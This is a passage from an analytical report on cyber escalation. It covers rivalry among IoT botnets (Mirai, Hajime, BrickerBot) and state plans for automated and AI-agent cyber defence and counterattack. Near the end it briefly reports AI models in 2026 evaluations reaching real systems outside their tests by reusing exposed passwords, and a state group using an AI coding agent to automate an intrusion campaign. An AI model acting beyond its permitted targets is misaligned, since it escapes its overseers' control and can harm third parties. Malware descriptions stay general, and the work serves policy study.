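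Sixteen months passed between the discovery of the server and the end of the operation, and Mustang Panda had been breaking into computers since at least 2014. Nobody could have obtained a warrant quickly enough to stop Blaster, which peaked within hours. The PlugX command also did less than Welchia, because it removed the malware without fixing the weakness that had let it in. The Justice Department could only encourage owners to update their software.

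A warrant would not have kept the Navy's network running, though it would have made somebody answerable for the damage. Testing might not have helped much either. A trial on a few computers would have shown Blaster disappearing and the patch going in, while the pings would have seemed harmless until thousands of machines were sending them. Even Welchia's expiry date, a sensible precaution, came months too late for the networks that it flooded in its first days. (BrickerBot, a later program that disabled insecure devices instead of repairing them, did damage that no expiry date could have undone.)

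The most important difference was control over the number of machines involved. The PlugX operation acted only on computers that were already infected, and none of them then contacted others. If the command had caused trouble, the FBI could have stopped sending it after the first few machines. Welchia's author could not do the same because the worm copied itself. Blaster also copied itself but produced lighter traffic, so a lower ping rate in Welchia might have spared the Navy. But the author had no evident way to lower the rate once copies were running on other people's computers.

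## Mirai, Hajime and BrickerBot on the same devices

From late 2016, several programs spread across the same home routers, security cameras and video recorders, and they could remove their rivals or shut them out. Some journalists called this a turf war. Mirai used the devices to attack websites, Hajime occupied them but has launched no known attacks, and BrickerBot disabled them.

### Why cameras and routers were worth taking

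Many of these devices accepted logins from anywhere on the internet and still had their factory password, which was often the same for every unit of a model. A program with a short list of passwords could therefore log in to hundreds of thousands of them. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced the passwords in Mirai's versions to 84 devices or manufacturers. Many of the devices could not update themselves, and their makers had no way to warn the owners.

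A botnet of cameras can send far more traffic than a single camera. On 21 September 2016, Mirai sent 623 gigabits a second at Krebs on Security, a blog about cybercrime. That was 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the blog since 2012. Botnet operators could use such floods for extortion or sell them to customers. They could also sell criminals the use of a device owner's internet connection, which hides where the criminals' traffic comes from.

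*Worm War*, a study by Hilt, Mercês and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, notes that nothing technical prevents several botnets from sharing a router, but their operators don't want to share its bandwidth. Operators could also lose devices easily, because early versions of Mirai and Hajime ran only in temporary memory. Restarting a camera removed them but left the factory password in place, so whichever program found the camera next could take it over.

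### What each program did to its rivals

A device infected with Mirai probed random internet addresses, tried a few factory passwords on any device that answered, and reported each success to a server, which triggered the infection. On a new device, Mirai shut down the services that accept remote logins, including the one it had used to get in. It also stopped any rival malware it recognised, including other versions of Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues first saw this aggressive removal of rivals in a sample from 29 September 2016, two months after Mirai appeared. The source code became public the next day, and competing operators were soon running their own versions.

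Researchers discovered Hajime in October 2016. It got into devices with almost the same list of passwords as Mirai and then blocked four of the entry points that such malware commonly used. It had no central server for police to seize, because infected devices passed updates to one another over BitTorrent's public file-sharing network. Radware's *Hajime* reports that the malware also deleted a rule that some internet providers relied on to manage their customers' routers, so its block could lock out the provider along with Mirai.

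Hajime's author claimed to be securing devices. Radware thought the author's intentions were probably good but asked why the program kept each device "hostage" and continued looking for more. Hajime could also receive new functions at any time, so whoever controlled it could have turned it into a weapon with one update.

BrickerBot's author, who used the names Janit0r and the Doctor, called the project "Internet Chemotherapy". According to Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices*, the program had 84 routines that tried to secure a device against other malware. When the author judged a device impossible to protect, "Plan B" erased its storage. Restarting such a device does not help, because the software it needs to start is gone.

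### Counting the infected devices

Mirai's probes had an accidental signature. One number in each probe, normally random, was equal to the probe's destination address. Antonakakis and colleagues searched for this signature in traffic reaching 4.7 million internet addresses from July 2016 to February 2017. They found it in probes from 55.4 million addresses, but providers often give a device a new address, so the researchers estimated the botnet's size from the number of devices probing at the start of each hour.

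Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. The number of infected devices then stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of the autumn. In late November, one version began to exploit a flaw in the remote management of home routers, and the total briefly reached 600,000. By the end of February, it had fallen to about 100,000.

Hajime was easier to count because its devices had to find one another by looking up a key calculated from each day's date, and anyone who knew the formula could look up the same key. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues looked it up every 16 minutes from late January to the end of May 2018 (*Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, 2019). They also contacted the devices they found and recorded the identifier that each copy of Hajime had generated for itself, which is more reliable than an address.

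Until late March, about 40,000 devices were active in Hajime at any time, but roughly 2,000 identifiers appeared or disappeared every 20 minutes, enough to replace the whole botnet in under seven hours. The median copy of Hajime lasted about five hours. Herwig and colleagues suspected that devices were restarting and then being reinfected, though they could not observe restarts from outside. A reinfected device got a new identifier, so the turnover does not show how many devices a rival infected in between.

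On 24 March 2018, Hajime's author released an update that exploited a flaw in MikroTik routers, using a technique from leaked CIA files. Hajime's devices check for updates at midnight GMT. The botnet averaged 42,674 devices in the last hour of that day and 71,026 in the first hour of the next, and it passed 93,000 a day later. An exploit for another make of router brought the botnet to its peak of 95,746 devices in May, 31 hours after the author added it.

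### How many devices BrickerBot destroyed

The only total for BrickerBot comes from its creator, who claimed two million devices in April 2017 and more than ten million when retiring that December. *BrickerBot*, a report by a researcher at the network security company F5, could not confirm the figure. F5 had recorded a lull in attacks on such devices earlier in 2017 and suggested BrickerBot or Hajime as a possible cause. BrickerBot's creator took this as confirmation and criticised F5 for not being more definite. F5 replied that it could only speculate without more data.

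It is also unclear what the author counted. The author said BrickerBot sometimes only deleted a device's route to the internet, which kept Mirai out for a while without destroying anything. If the total includes such cases, one device could appear in it many times. Repeated counting can make a total much larger than the number of devices. In four months, Herwig and colleagues collected 10.5 million identifiers from Hajime, a botnet that never had more than 96,000 devices active at once.

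A total of ten million destroyed devices is hard to reconcile with the size of Mirai, which peaked at 600,000. It is possible, because Mirai's versions could not enter every insecure device and BrickerBot was active for a year. But the loss of that many routers and cameras should have left more evidence than a lull in one company's data. The reported outages show that BrickerBot, or something like it, could disable tens of thousands of devices, far fewer than ten million.

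### Outages in California and India

On 10 April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a provider in rural California, lost their internet and telephone connections. All of them had the same model of Zyxel modem. The company found the cause fairly quickly but soon ran out of replacement modems, and Loeb (2017) reports that the last customers waited until 22 April.

SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider* blamed the Sierra Tel outage on two malware families competing for the modems. The security company Tripwire named them as Mirai and BrickerBot. SC Media and Tripwire both relied on the news site Bleeping Computer, which had corresponded with BrickerBot's author. According to Slashdot's *US ISP Goes Down As Two Malware Families Go To War*, BrickerBot's author said that it had been active on Sierra Tel's network, but that other malware had just infected large numbers of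 the modems and might have caused some of the trouble. Sierra Tel said only that somebody had launched malware to cause disruption.

The damage seems more likely to have come from BrickerBot alone than from an interaction between the two programs. Customers could have cleared Mirai by restarting their modems, but these modems had to be replaced or repaired. BrickerBot could have disabled them whether or not Mirai was there. Mirai may still have given BrickerBot's author a reason to target that network.

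The Indian state-owned internet providers BSNL and MTNL lost more than 60,000 connections between 25 and 29 July 2017. BrickerBot's author claimed credit (Loeb, 2017). The malware got in through factory passwords, and modems that customers reset were reportedly still vulnerable.

BrickerBot's author also claimed a part in the Deutsche Telekom outage of November 2016, which others attributed to the version of Mirai that exploited home routers. According to F5, the author said BrickerBot had cut vulnerable routers off from the internet to keep Mirai from taking them over. No one has independently confirmed this, but if it is true, Deutsche Telekom's customers lost service partly because someone was trying to protect them.

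A later attack destroyed far more equipment. In October 2023, about half the customers of Windstream, an American provider with just under 1.2 million households, lost their connections within three days. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed* reports that resets did not work and the provider had to replace the routers. Researchers blamed malware called Chalubo, which had installed damaged operating software. Only Windstream's routers failed, which suggests an attack on one company rather than a contest for devices. But whatever the motive, losing a router can leave a household with no other way to get online in rural areas, where most of Windstream's customers live.

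### Was it a turf war?

When two of these programs reached the same device, the encounter was short and one-sided. Mirai either terminated the rival or, if the way in was closed, moved on. A terminated copy could not retaliate. Its operator lost one device, and the remaining copies kept probing as before. They could not have responded by probing faster, because Mirai's original code set no limit on the rate and each device already probed as fast as it could.

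These programs competed for the same devices, but the programs themselves did not form the kind of closed loop that flash escalation needs. One program could drive out another by capturing more devices, which left fewer for its rival and so fewer copies of the rival searching for new ones.

The exchanges that did build up ran through people, and took days or weeks:

- Mirai's operators began exploiting the home-router flaw on 26 November 2016. Hajime's author first used the same flaw on 27 December, tried it on a few devices for two weeks, and released it widely on 11 January.
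- After researchers described a weakness in Hajime's encryption, its author repaired it and adopted the name that they had given the program.
- From November 2016 to February 2017, Mirai's operators produced 48 new lists of usernames and passwords, often changing the original list in different ways.

Operators also attacked one another directly. Antonakakis and colleagues found that Mirai attacks had targeted 47 of the 484 addresses of Mirai control servers. They sorted the servers into 93 groups by the commands each server gave, and 26 groups had been attacked at least once. If the victims struck back, the attacks would form a closed loop, though people chose the targets. The published figures don't show whether one attack provoked another.

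"Turf war" therefore describes the operators fairly well, but not their programs. It also misleads about motive, because much of this was business rather than a defense of territory out of pride or anger. Days after the Deutsche Telekom outage, Krebs on Security (2016) reported that the criminals behind it were dividing a botnet of several hundred thousand devices among separate control servers. A researcher who had followed them thought they were probably running a commercial service.

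### Did the contest reduce infections?

BrickerBot's author wanted fewer devices to be available for attacks, and also wanted to push manufacturers into making safer ones. A simple model shows why destroying devices could achieve the first aim while locking rivals out might not. Suppose *V* devices are vulnerable and *I* of them are infected. Restarts free infected devices at a rate *μ*, and each infected device captures free ones at a rate *β* for every free device there is to find:

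d*I*/d*t* = *β* (*V* − *I*) *I* − *μ* *I*

The number of infected devices settles at *V* − *μ*/*β*, leaving *μ*/*β* devices free. If 300,000 devices are vulnerable and restarts balance captures when 60,000 are free, then 240,000 are infected.

If a rival program spreads twice as fast and also blocks other programs from the devices it infects, it can sustain itself with only 30,000 free devices. That is too few for the slower program, which dies out. The total number of infected devices rises to 270,000. If the faster program is Hajime, the websites that Mirai used to attack are still better off, as long as Hajime's author launches no attacks.

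Destroying half of the vulnerable devices reduces infections much more. The original program still needs 60,000 free devices, so the number infected falls from 240,000 to 90,000, a drop of more than 60 percent. This reduction lasts only while *V* stays low, and F5 noted that an owner may replace a destroyed device with one that is just as insecure. The real programs also entered devices through different flaws, so competition and destruction would have worked less evenly than they do in the model.

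Mirai shrank from 300,000 devices to 100,000 in the months when BrickerBot was starting, but the decline was concentrated in a few networks. Infections at Telefónica Colombia fell by 38,589, or 98.5 percent, and three providers accounted for 30 percent of the total decline. Over the same period, infections at Telefónica's Argentine network rose from about 100 to nearly 3,400. Antonakakis and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that some providers had acted. They also credited Deutsche Telekom's quick repair of its routers for much of the fall after the November peak. BrickerBot may have contributed, but breaking 38,000 Colombian customers' devices would have caused an outage more than half the size of the one in India.

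Hajime may also account for some of the decline, since a device that it took from Mirai would have dropped out of a count of Mirai's probes. The traces from early 2017 that Herwig and colleagues found suggest 5,000 to 15,000 Hajime devices at a time. They consider this an undercount because it covers only some types of device, but the number is small compared with a loss of 200,000.

Other evidence from BrickerBot's active year shows little sign of a shortage of infected devices. For *The Evolution of Bashlite and Mirai IoT Botnets* (2018), Marzano, Alexander and colleagues ran 47 decoy devices in Brazil from January to November 2017, which received commands from nearly 2.4 million addresses. Because addresses change, the number of attacking devices was lower, but plenty of infected devices clearly remained. Satori, a later version of Mirai, infected almost 700,000 devices at its peak, more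 than Mirai did, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025).

In the retirement message quoted in SC Media's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations*, BrickerBot's author called the project a technical success but feared that it was hiding the threat and so harming public understanding of it. Researchers kept warning of dangerous new botnets that soon faded, and the author thought this made the warnings look like false alarms. *Deobfuscating BrickerBot* (2018) adds that the author suggested manufacturers might have become complacent as a result, which would have defeated the project's second aim.

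### Did it produce tougher malware?

Malware for these devices became harder to remove. Alrawi, Lever and colleagues (2021) collected more than 166,000 samples during 2019 for *The Circle Of Life*. Early programs had mostly relied on factory passwords or a single flaw, but by the end of 2019 reports on Mirai's descendants had covered 70 ways of exploiting flaws, in nine categories of device. Some samples could survive a restart. Others kept running for longer by disabling the mechanism that restarts a device when its software misbehaves.

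Rivalry would favour these features. A program that survives restarts does not have to compete for the device again every few hours, and one that exploits a new flaw can infect devices that its rivals have not reached. Hajime's author added a way to survive restarts in March 2018, two days after the MikroTik update. The median life of a copy rose from 5.6 hours in the period 8–18 March to 6.9 hours in the period 14–24 April, although this may be because people restart the newly infected routers less often than other devices.

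But the same features also help against owners who switch a router off and providers who block factory passwords. About 15 percent of the samples were compressed or disguised to escape detection, which protects them mainly from antivirus companies. Showing that rivalry selected for tougher malware would require comparing how long programs with and without these features kept their devices, which a collection of samples does not record.

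Early in Mirai's history, the versions that changed fastest did not always produce the largest botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues divided Mirai's control servers into 33 groups and estimated the size of each group's botnet from how often devices at a large American internet provider looked up its servers. One group changed its malware very quickly, adding several passwords, but ranked only 19th. The group with the most lookups showed no sign of changing its malware. An operator who started early, or had better servers, could apparently do well without improving the program.

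### Rivalries since 2019

By 2020, removing rival malware was a standard feature. Hilt and colleagues found it in versions of Mirai and of two older families, Kaiten and Qbot. The source code for all three was freely available. A botnet called Momentum ended any process whose name was on a list of 438. Sellers on criminal forums advertised their "bot killers", and a beginner could pay a little over $150 for a package that included one.

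Attacks on routers rose sharply during this competition. Trend Micro's software recorded 9 million attempts to guess router passwords in January 2019 and 249 million in December. The company thought infected routers were the most likely source, but could not tell how many of the attempts came from them. The figures do not show that competition caused the increase, because cheap malware would raise the number of attempts even if the operators never competed.

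The largest recent contest involved a botnet called Aisuru, which appeared in late 2024. In October 2025 its devices helped launch a variant, Kimwolf, that could infect devices on a home's internal network, which the router normally shields. This greatly enlarged the pool of devices that botnets could compete for, as the home-router flaw had done for Mirai. The security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf exploited on 2 January 2026. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but Krebs on Security (2026) reports that several other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices.

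On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized servers and internet domains behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. Together the four had infected more than three million devices. That figure is probably a running total, so it is not comparable with the 600,000 devices Mirai held at one time. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* puts their strongest attacks at about 30 terabits a second, nearly 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* reports that the operators also sold access to the devices for other crimes, which made each device worth more to them than its attack traffic alone.

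The seizures acted as a brake and, unlike BrickerBot, left the devices working, though many remained insecure. In June, StormWall, which sells protection against such attacks, said the operation had not improved the situation in Russia, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026).

New botnets have kept appearing. In August, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described a botnet that builds on Mirai's code and uses infected devices to relay other people's traffic. Nozomi Networks' *KATARU* describes another that adds encrypted communication and checks for researchers' analysis tools.

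FlyLegit, which has been spreading since late 2025, uses less novel methods. Chinese researchers counted about 2,015 active infected devices in mainland China in early September 2026, according to IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026). The botnet ends competing processes and survives restarts, but it gets in through weak passwords and old flaws, including the router flaw that took Hajime to its peak in May 2018.

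## What states have automated in cyber defence, and how fast they could strike back

The people behind Mirai and Hajime took days or weeks to respond to each other because someone had to write each new version. Flash escalation between states would need programs that respond without human input. Their responses would also have to alter the other side's systems, which most defensive actions do not do.

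### Which defensive actions could close a loop

The table orders five common actions by how far they reach beyond the defender's own network.

| Action | What it changes | Effect on the other state's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | The defender's own connections | None, though the attacker finds a route closed |
| Isolate a machine | A computer the defender owns | None, though the attacker loses access to it |
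| Patch a flaw | The defender's own software | None, though the attacker's method stops working |
| Disrupt an attacker's server | A computer the attacker controls, which may belong to somebody else | Direct, if the server belongs to the other state |
| Counterattack | The other state's computers and networks | Direct |

Only disruption and counterattack can produce the loop in the 2015 scenario, where B's defences attack A's infrastructure and A's defences reply. Even then, the conflict becomes more severe only if A's program responds to the loss of a server by attacking more of B's systems, or more important ones. If it switches to a spare server instead, the two sides compete for servers, much as the botnets did.

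Blocking can also form a loop, but a less dangerous one. An attacking program that finds one route blocked may try another, which the defence then blocks too. The damage stays on the defender's side, where each new block may cut off legitimate users. Blocking on a national scale is a partial exception. If two states automatically blocked networks in each other's territory, and each treated a block as a hostile act, they could quickly cut most of the links between them. That would hurt businesses in both countries, but the escalation would stop once the two were completely disconnected, and each state could lift its own blocks.

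### What runs today

Programs that detect an attack and block it at the edge of a network had existed for decades by 2014, according to a Wired passage quoted in Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014). More recently, militaries have begun to use AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses its own steps towards a goal. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) reports that by August 2026, US Army Cyber Command had 17 units of agents searching the Defense Department's own network every day. A task force of eight to ten people, set up in April, took about 45 days to create and train agents that copied how people work. Other agents played the attacker in tests.

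Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in August that people still answered for every risk and that no agent could accept one itself. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Eubank told an Army conference in October that all agent work had a human in the loop, meaning that people take part in it or supervise it. Staff watch agents do routine tasks, and a board within the command decides which of those tasks an agent may do alone.

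How much this restrains the agents depends on what the human does. A person who approves each action can stop any of them, but one who reads a report every evening can only stop the next day's. Ceder reports that the agents checked in with their human teams daily. Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent would do about three months of an officer's work between check-ins. But the agents were not operating alone, so people may have been watching more closely than the daily schedule suggests.

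US Cyber Command, which directs the US military's cyber operations, was testing different levels of human oversight of AI in April but had ruled out fully autonomous deployment, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). An official quoted by Axios said existing military rules, rather than new ones for AI, cover the risk of hitting hospitals and schools.

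None of these statements describes a program that counterattacks by itself. They also come from one country, and a loop between states needs two opponents. Much less is public about what China or Russia lets its defensive programs do.

### What Britain and the United States plan

On 7 July 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, published a plan for a national system called Cyber Shield. "Red" agents would probe British networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them, under the control of the organisations that own the networks. According to Computer Weekly, the agents would not necessarily need human intervention to do this.

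Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists six requirements for Britain's planned Cyber Shield. Four are defensive tasks: scanning for exposed weaknesses, finding and fixing flaws, detecting and containing intruders, and automatically blocking malicious domains and networks. The other two are reliable AI that can explain its results and a way for different organisations' agents to communicate securely. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing does not, and the plan has no timeline.

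All of these actions would change British systems or connections, so Cyber Shield as described could not complete a feedback loop with another state. It gives little evidence of whether Britain would automate a counterattack, because the National Cyber Force, a separate organisation, carries out the country's offensive operations.

Even the defensive part is hard to automate. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why in September in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). An attacker's program can detect when it has succeeded, for example when its malware makes contact from inside the target. Defence often has no such signal. It also takes place on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*,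 Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy remains an unsolved problem.

The article suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Blocking one address does well on most of these criteria, since the defender can lift the block within seconds. A counterattack does badly because it affects systems the defender does not own and may not understand, and the other side may not let the defender reverse it.

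But Chismon's argument implies a risk of escalation, because engineers may find it easier to automate a counterattack than a repair. Like any attack, a counterattack gives a clear technical signal that defence lacks, since a program can check whether the enemy's server has stopped responding. The program would have more trouble measuring whether the counterattack had persuaded the enemy to stop, which is the result a government wants.

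American plans go further than Britain's. In its cyber strategy, the US promises to adopt agentic AI for "network defense and disruption", as Just Security notes, and disruption usually means acting on someone else's systems. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a military strategy emphasising offensive operations and AI.

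The most specific plan is ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme for agents that move through computer networks and "neutralize" targets. Much of the plan is on the public website of the innovation centre that runs the programme with the command. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work on systems with no connection to other networks, according to the centre's event page, cited in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026). In an example from the Army's slides, the software searches the network from one laptop to find more devices, then builds a separate version of itself for each type, such as a Windows PC, an Apple desktop or an iPad.

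Companies submitted 65 proposals, five presented theirs in October, and the Army picked one on 8 October. The slides showed a prototype due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. But the Army had not yet awarded the contract when it made its choice, so six months of work would last until at least April 2027.

ECHOTRIBBLE suggests that the command wants less human involvement in a future attack tool than it accepts in its current ones. This does not contradict Eubank's statement about a human in the loop, which described the agents in use in October.

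### What leaks and Snowden allege

The claim that ECHOTRIBBLE is mainly for attack comes from leaked documents. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) gives details of papers that the command had sent to possible contractors. Stanciuc adds that, in a question-and-answer document, neutralising a target can mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting the threat from it.

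Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's article, reports that the agents would contact the Army as little as possible and delete themselves when finished. The Army could give them "predefined triggers" that determine what they attack and where. Army Cyber Command did not answer questions about safeguards.

The published details describe ECHOTRIBBLE as a tool that somebody decides to release. It would become an automated counterattack if it had a trigger that an attack on an American network could set off, but the details do not mention one. In an exchange that began with such a tool, a person would still start each American move, unless the Army later connected the agents to its defences.

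MonsterMind, an older alleged programme, would have made that connection. In August 2014, Wired published interviews with Edward Snowden, a former contractor who leaked secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. According to the passage Schneier quotes, MonsterMind would look for traffic patterns that indicate a foreign attack, block the attack, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement". The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* repeated the account and mentioned the risk of starting a war by accident.

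Wired's coverage was inconsistent about the counterattack. Another of its articles, which the mailing list Infowarrior carried as *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, says only that the NSA could one day design the program to return fire. Snowden did not specify whether the counterstrike would disable the attacking system or only the malicious tools on it. Disabling only the tools is much less likely to provoke a reply.

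All public information about MonsterMind depends on Snowden's account, so it is unclear whether the NSA built it or ever let it strike back. Snowden objected that an automatic counterattack could hit an innocent country whose computers the attacker had used, and that objection is sound either way.

### A weapons policy that leaves out cyberspace

The 2023 version of the American policy on autonomous weapons would not have covered MonsterMind or ECHOTRIBBLE. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. The weapons must complete their task within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities"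 (DefenseScoop, 2023).

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version and, if so, whether it still excludes cyberspace. The memorandum was meant to speed up the adoption of AI and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, so it would be surprising if a new version extended to cyber operations.

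Even if the directive covered cyberspace, it might allow a fast defence without senior approval. The 2023 text waives the review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Those weapons intercept incoming attacks, which is similar to blocking hostile traffic. A counterattack would be more like a missile battery that automatically fired at the country the missiles came from, and the waiver does not cover that.

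### Why counterattacks have been slow and rare

The comparison with markets has a serious weakness. Bordeebook's program could respond to profnath's price changes at once because it only had to change the price on its own listing, and a trading program already has a connection to the exchange. A state that wants to strike back has to identify the attacker, choose a target, find a way in, build or adapt a tool, test it and get approval. A tool made for one network may not work on another, and the other side can close the way in at any time without knowing that anyone was using it.

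Cyber operations depend on secretly exploiting systems that somebody else designed and runs. Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that this creates a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which gaining one tends to mean losing some of the others. A hurried counterattack is therefore likely to do little damage or have unintended effects.

Faster replies may be weaker, which would lower each side's reaction factor and damp the feedback loop. They may also be harder to control, in which case a reply can do far more than its owner intended and raise the loop's gain for that round. In 2017, for example, Russia's NotPetya attack, aimed mainly at Ukraine, spread through accounting software to companies around the world.

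States have also mostly chosen mild responses. In December 2020, American officials learned that Russian intelligence had entered federal agencies through SolarWinds software. Washington's main public response, four months later, was to impose sanctions and expel diplomats.

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan offer several reasons in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). A state may lack access to a suitable target when it needs one, and the effects of an operation tend to be limited and temporary. Operations also usually happen in secret, so a government can let one pass without looking weak in public.

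Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber operations can relieve pressure in relatively peaceful times, because they give states a way to act short of force. In an acute crisis, the same capabilities could speed up escalation, since each side may fear losing its chance if it waits. Israel's behaviour in May 2019 fits this pattern. It bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers when the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

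Faster, automated tools would weaken restraint if states have held back because they could not strike at the right moment, but not if leaders have preferred to hold back and continue to make the decision themselves. It is unclear from past cases which reason matters more, because replies so far have been both slow to prepare and decided by people.

### How much of the delay AI removes

AI has already shortened some of the slow steps. The NCSC said in July 2026 that attackers using AI could do in minutes some work that had taken weeks, such as scouting a network and finding its flaws. In December it argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the best models had changed the risk for every organisation.

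In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a campaign against about thirty targets. The group used AI to automate 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to Just Security.

The remaining 10 to 20 percent matters a great deal for speed. If AI does a share *p* of the preparation *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole preparation becomes faster by a factor of

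1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Eubank's comparison of two days with six months makes *s* about 90. As a rough illustration, if that speedup applied to 80 to 90 percent of the work of preparing a counterattack, preparation that used to take 180 days would take between 20 and 38. Nearly all of that time would go to the steps that AI did not speed up.

That would still be too slow for flash escalation. If each side answers with 1.5 times what it receives, the loop gain is 2.25, and the exchange grows tenfold in a little under six replies:

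| Time each reply takes | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.8 years |
| 38 days | 7 months |
| 20 days | 4 months |
| 1 hour | Under 6 hours |

A state can strike back within an hour without any AI if it has already broken into its opponent's networks in peacetime and left a way back in. American agencies said in February 2024 that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had done this in networks that run energy, water and transport. The objection that cyberattacks take too long to prepare is therefore strong for a counterattack improvised during a clash, but much weaker for one prepared in advance.

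Prepared access runs out, however, because using it usually reveals it. Suppose each side has a way into 20 of the other's systems and answers every strike by hitting twice as many. A hits one system, B two, A four and B eight. A now needs to hit 16 but can reach only 15 more, so the doubling ends at the fifth strike, with 30 systems hit. If each side starts with access to 200, the doubling ends at the ninth strike, with 370 hit. A limited stock limits the harm, but it does not slow the exchange, which could be over before anyone intervened.

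AI agents could raise that limit by finding new ways into networks during the exchange. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argued that autonomous cyber weapons were technically feasible, and that rivalry between states and the nature of cyberspace meant they could lead to catastrophe. They proposed political measures, defensive AI, and backups that work without computers.

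ECHOTRIBBLE is evidence that the Army is trying to build the kind of system Dubber and Lazar argued militaries could build. Software that adapts its copies to each new device would not depend on a fixed list of prepared targets. The Army would still need a way into the first device, and there is no public evidence yet that the software works against a defended network.

Maschmeyer's trade-off also applies to faster agents. Martin reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. This supports the claim that AI makes access easier, but it also shows that developers could not always keep the models to their intended targets. According to Bot Mutiny, Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, raised the same concern about ECHOTRIBBLE.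 An agent might reach its target through computers the enemy had taken over at an American water company, and disable those too.

### The steps that remain slow

Identifying the attacker is likely to stay slow when the attacker is trying to mislead. AI can compare malware and traffic quickly, but the evidence linking an operation to a government may come from spies or intercepted messages, which cannot be obtained on demand. An automatic system could skip this step and strike whatever machine the attack came from, but it would risk hitting the wrong country.

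Some targets are also hard to enter at any speed. Software can reach a computer with no network connection only by a physical route, such as an infected device that somebody plugs in, and this may take months. Systems that control power stations or weapons often have unusual equipment, so an attacker may need a copy of it to test an attack.

The United States formally requires such tools to be tested. *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), took effect on 15 July and sets policy and procedures for evaluating them. A military can test a tool long before a conflict, but not against a network it has not yet seen. When it tests agents that adapt as they spread, their behaviour may also differ each time.

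Unlike these other steps, approval is one a government can shorten simply by deciding to. Pre-delegation, which is authority given in advance to act without asking again, would eliminate the wait. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Secretary of the Army, has discussed moving in this direction for defence. According to Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*, he suggested that human oversight might remain the default in peacetime, but that the Army might need a different threshold for agents during a wave of attacks in wartime.

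Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that officials and technology companies at an Army exercise in April also discussed which defensive processes could eventually run without people, and how to lure and manipulate an enemy's agents. Authorising a program in advance to block or isolate machines would not give it the power to strike another state. If a government also authorised prepared counterattacks in advance, a reply could take minutes, and the pressure to grant that authority would be greatest in the kind of crisis where Healey and Jervis expect restraint to fail.

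## Which features of the cases carry over to state cyber defence

If two governments authorised prepared counterattacks in advance, their programs could respond to each other within minutes. They would be slower than the trading programs of 2010 but much faster than the booksellers' programs or the botnet operators. The table compares the four main cases with state cyber defence on speed and nine other features.

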